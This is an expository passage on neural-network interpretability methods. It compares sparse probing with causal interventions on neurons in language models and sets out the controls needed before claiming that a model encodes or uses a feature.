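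Zeroing selected neurons can give misleading results even when zeroing random neurons has almost no effect. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a model choosing between two capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other questions also did almost nothing, because those activations were nearly the same for every question. Later layers relied on that constant signal, and zeroing removed it. The neurons affected the output, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

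### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov asked whether the neurons that best predict a grammatical attribute are also the ones a model uses for it. They took the three rankings from their classifier swap (linear weights, Gaussian search and difference in means), changed the top neurons from each ranking inside multilingual BERT, and ran the rest of the model to predict the word.

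Zeroing neurons was uninformative. In layer 2 they could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions without changing the output, and when errors did appear they were mostly common words or stray punctuation. So they moved the activations towards a different value of the attribute instead:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

$q_j(z)$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ for words with the current value $z$ (say, present tense), and $q_j(z')$ is the average for the target value $z'$ (past tense). The factor $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the last. A successful intervention turns "makes" into "made". If the output is "prepared", the intervention has changed more than the tense.

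The table gives the share of predictions that kept the right dictionary word but changed the attribute, for interventions in layer 12. The number in brackets is how many neurons had been changed when changing more stopped helping.

| Attribute | Linear weights | Gaussian search | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
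| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The difference in means had usually been the weakest of the three rankings for probing, but here it got the best result on two of the attributes and needed the fewest neurons on all three. The Gaussian search, which had been the best at choosing small sets for a probe, did worst. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it.

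However, the comparison favours the difference-in-means ranking. Each neuron moves by an amount proportional to $q_j(z') - q_j(z)$, which is almost exactly what that ranking sorts by. At the same rank, a neuron whose class means differ by 2 moves four times as far as one whose means differ by 0.5. The ranking's top neurons therefore move the most in total, which should change more words whether or not the model especially depends on them. Moving them also caused more unwanted changes. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 neurons altered 49% of predictions, and intended changes made up 37 of those 49 percentage points.

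The bias may also have helped the linear weights against the Gaussian search, since the linear ranking usually overlaps more with the difference in means. In XLM-R, a second multilingual model, the linear weights did about as well as the difference in means. A fairer test would use interventions of the same total size for every ranking. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking can succeed at probing or intervention without succeeding at both, but weaker evidence that the difference in means is the way to find the neurons a model uses.

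Later work on learned features supports the same conclusion. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) replaced a model's MLP layers with sparse features and traced which of them contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the next word. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time but left the probe's score almost the same.

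This separation results partly from the selection method, because each group was chosen for its influence on one target and not the other. A model might also use its information about toxicity several words later. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked SAE latents by their alignment with a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. It then compared the effects of removing equal-sized groups of latents. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed the output substantially more often than removing latents important only to the probe, or random ones. Many latents with large probe weights therefore seem to reflect what the model is doing without driving it.

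*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses the term "dead weight" for a large probe weight on a direction that has almost no effect on the output. A dimension that a probe uses only to cancel noise could easily be an example. According to the study's subtitle, probes without regularisation favour features that fail under intervention, which is another reason to keep a penalty in the full probe when using its weights to select dimensions.

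### Probes as a way to find candidates

Defenders of sparse probing can accept most of this. Gurnee and colleagues describe its main use as finding relevant neurons quickly and precisely, and they acknowledge that probing gives limited insight into causation. On this view, a sparse probe identifies candidate neurons, and later tests establish what they represent and whether the model uses them.

The argument for selecting a small set of dimensions before intervening is mostly that it saves compute. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) states, "A probe sweep is cheap; an intervention sweep is expensive." *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) looks for the neurons behind invented references in a model with 64 layers of 27,648 neurons, or 1.77 million in all. Intervening on each neuron separately for 100 prompts would take 177 million runs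 of the model. The study first narrows the neurons down to a small, stable set, then intervenes on those. With 20 candidates, the same 100 prompts would take 2,000 runs.

Antverg and Belinkov's results support this use of probes. When they moved activations towards another attribute value, the top neurons of every ranking, even the worst one, had much more effect than randomly ordered neurons, and the bottom neurons had almost none.

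Probes are no longer the only way to shortlist neurons with little compute. Yavuz ranked every neuron in the layers he studied by multiplying the proposed change in its activation by the gradient of the output, which estimates the effect of an intervention without running it. He then ran real interventions on the 300 highest-ranked neurons. This seems a better starting point for finding what drives a particular answer, because it estimates influence directly. A probe is more useful for features that may never show up in the next word, such as whether the model represents a quotation as toxic.

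A list of candidates can also include dimensions that have little effect on the model and omit ones that matter. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking* found a direction that a probe could read in each of two models. Intervening along it had a clear effect in Chameleon-7B but no significant effect in BAGEL. A follow-up test of the candidates catches the first kind of error, but it can't find neurons missing from the list. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe may leave out important neurons because they duplicate ones it has already chosen.

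### Checks for each claim

The evidence that the dimensions are predictive is their score on an untouched test set, compared with the score of the same number of random dimensions. This comparison can make a high score much less impressive. In Mistral-7B, H-Neurons detected made-up answers about non-existent things with 91.1% accuracy, but random neurons reached 80.9%.

A claim about what a neuron means needs token-by-token activations from a wide range of text, including weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest. It also helps to check text where the feature should be absent, such as English text for a French neuron. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests whether the label is stable by resampling the probing data many times, naming the neuron's concept from each sample, and reporting how often each name comes up. A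 stable name can still be wrong if the whole dataset lacks the other things that activate the neuron. In the arXiv example, resampling would not have revealed the section titles if the data had contained none.

To test whether a selected set of dimensions is unique, a researcher can repeat the selection on bootstrap samples and compare L1 with L2, as Cavus and colleagues did. The most direct test is to remove the selected dimensions, select again from the rest and refit. If the second set scores nearly as well, the first is not unique. Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeating this removal to list all the important neurons. The result may be a group of interchangeable neurons, which is a valid finding.

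Showing that a model uses the information in the selected neurons requires intervening on them and predicting in advance which outputs should change and in which direction. Replacing activations with values from other inputs is safer than setting them to zero. The controls should include many random sets of neurons from the same layers, and the significance test should compare the selected set with those. Cavus and colleagues also propose, but have not yet run, a harder control, intervening on unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If this has the same effect, the model may well use the information, but the selected neurons have no special role. Testing unrelated abilities would show whether the intervention changed the feature or just made the model worse at everything.
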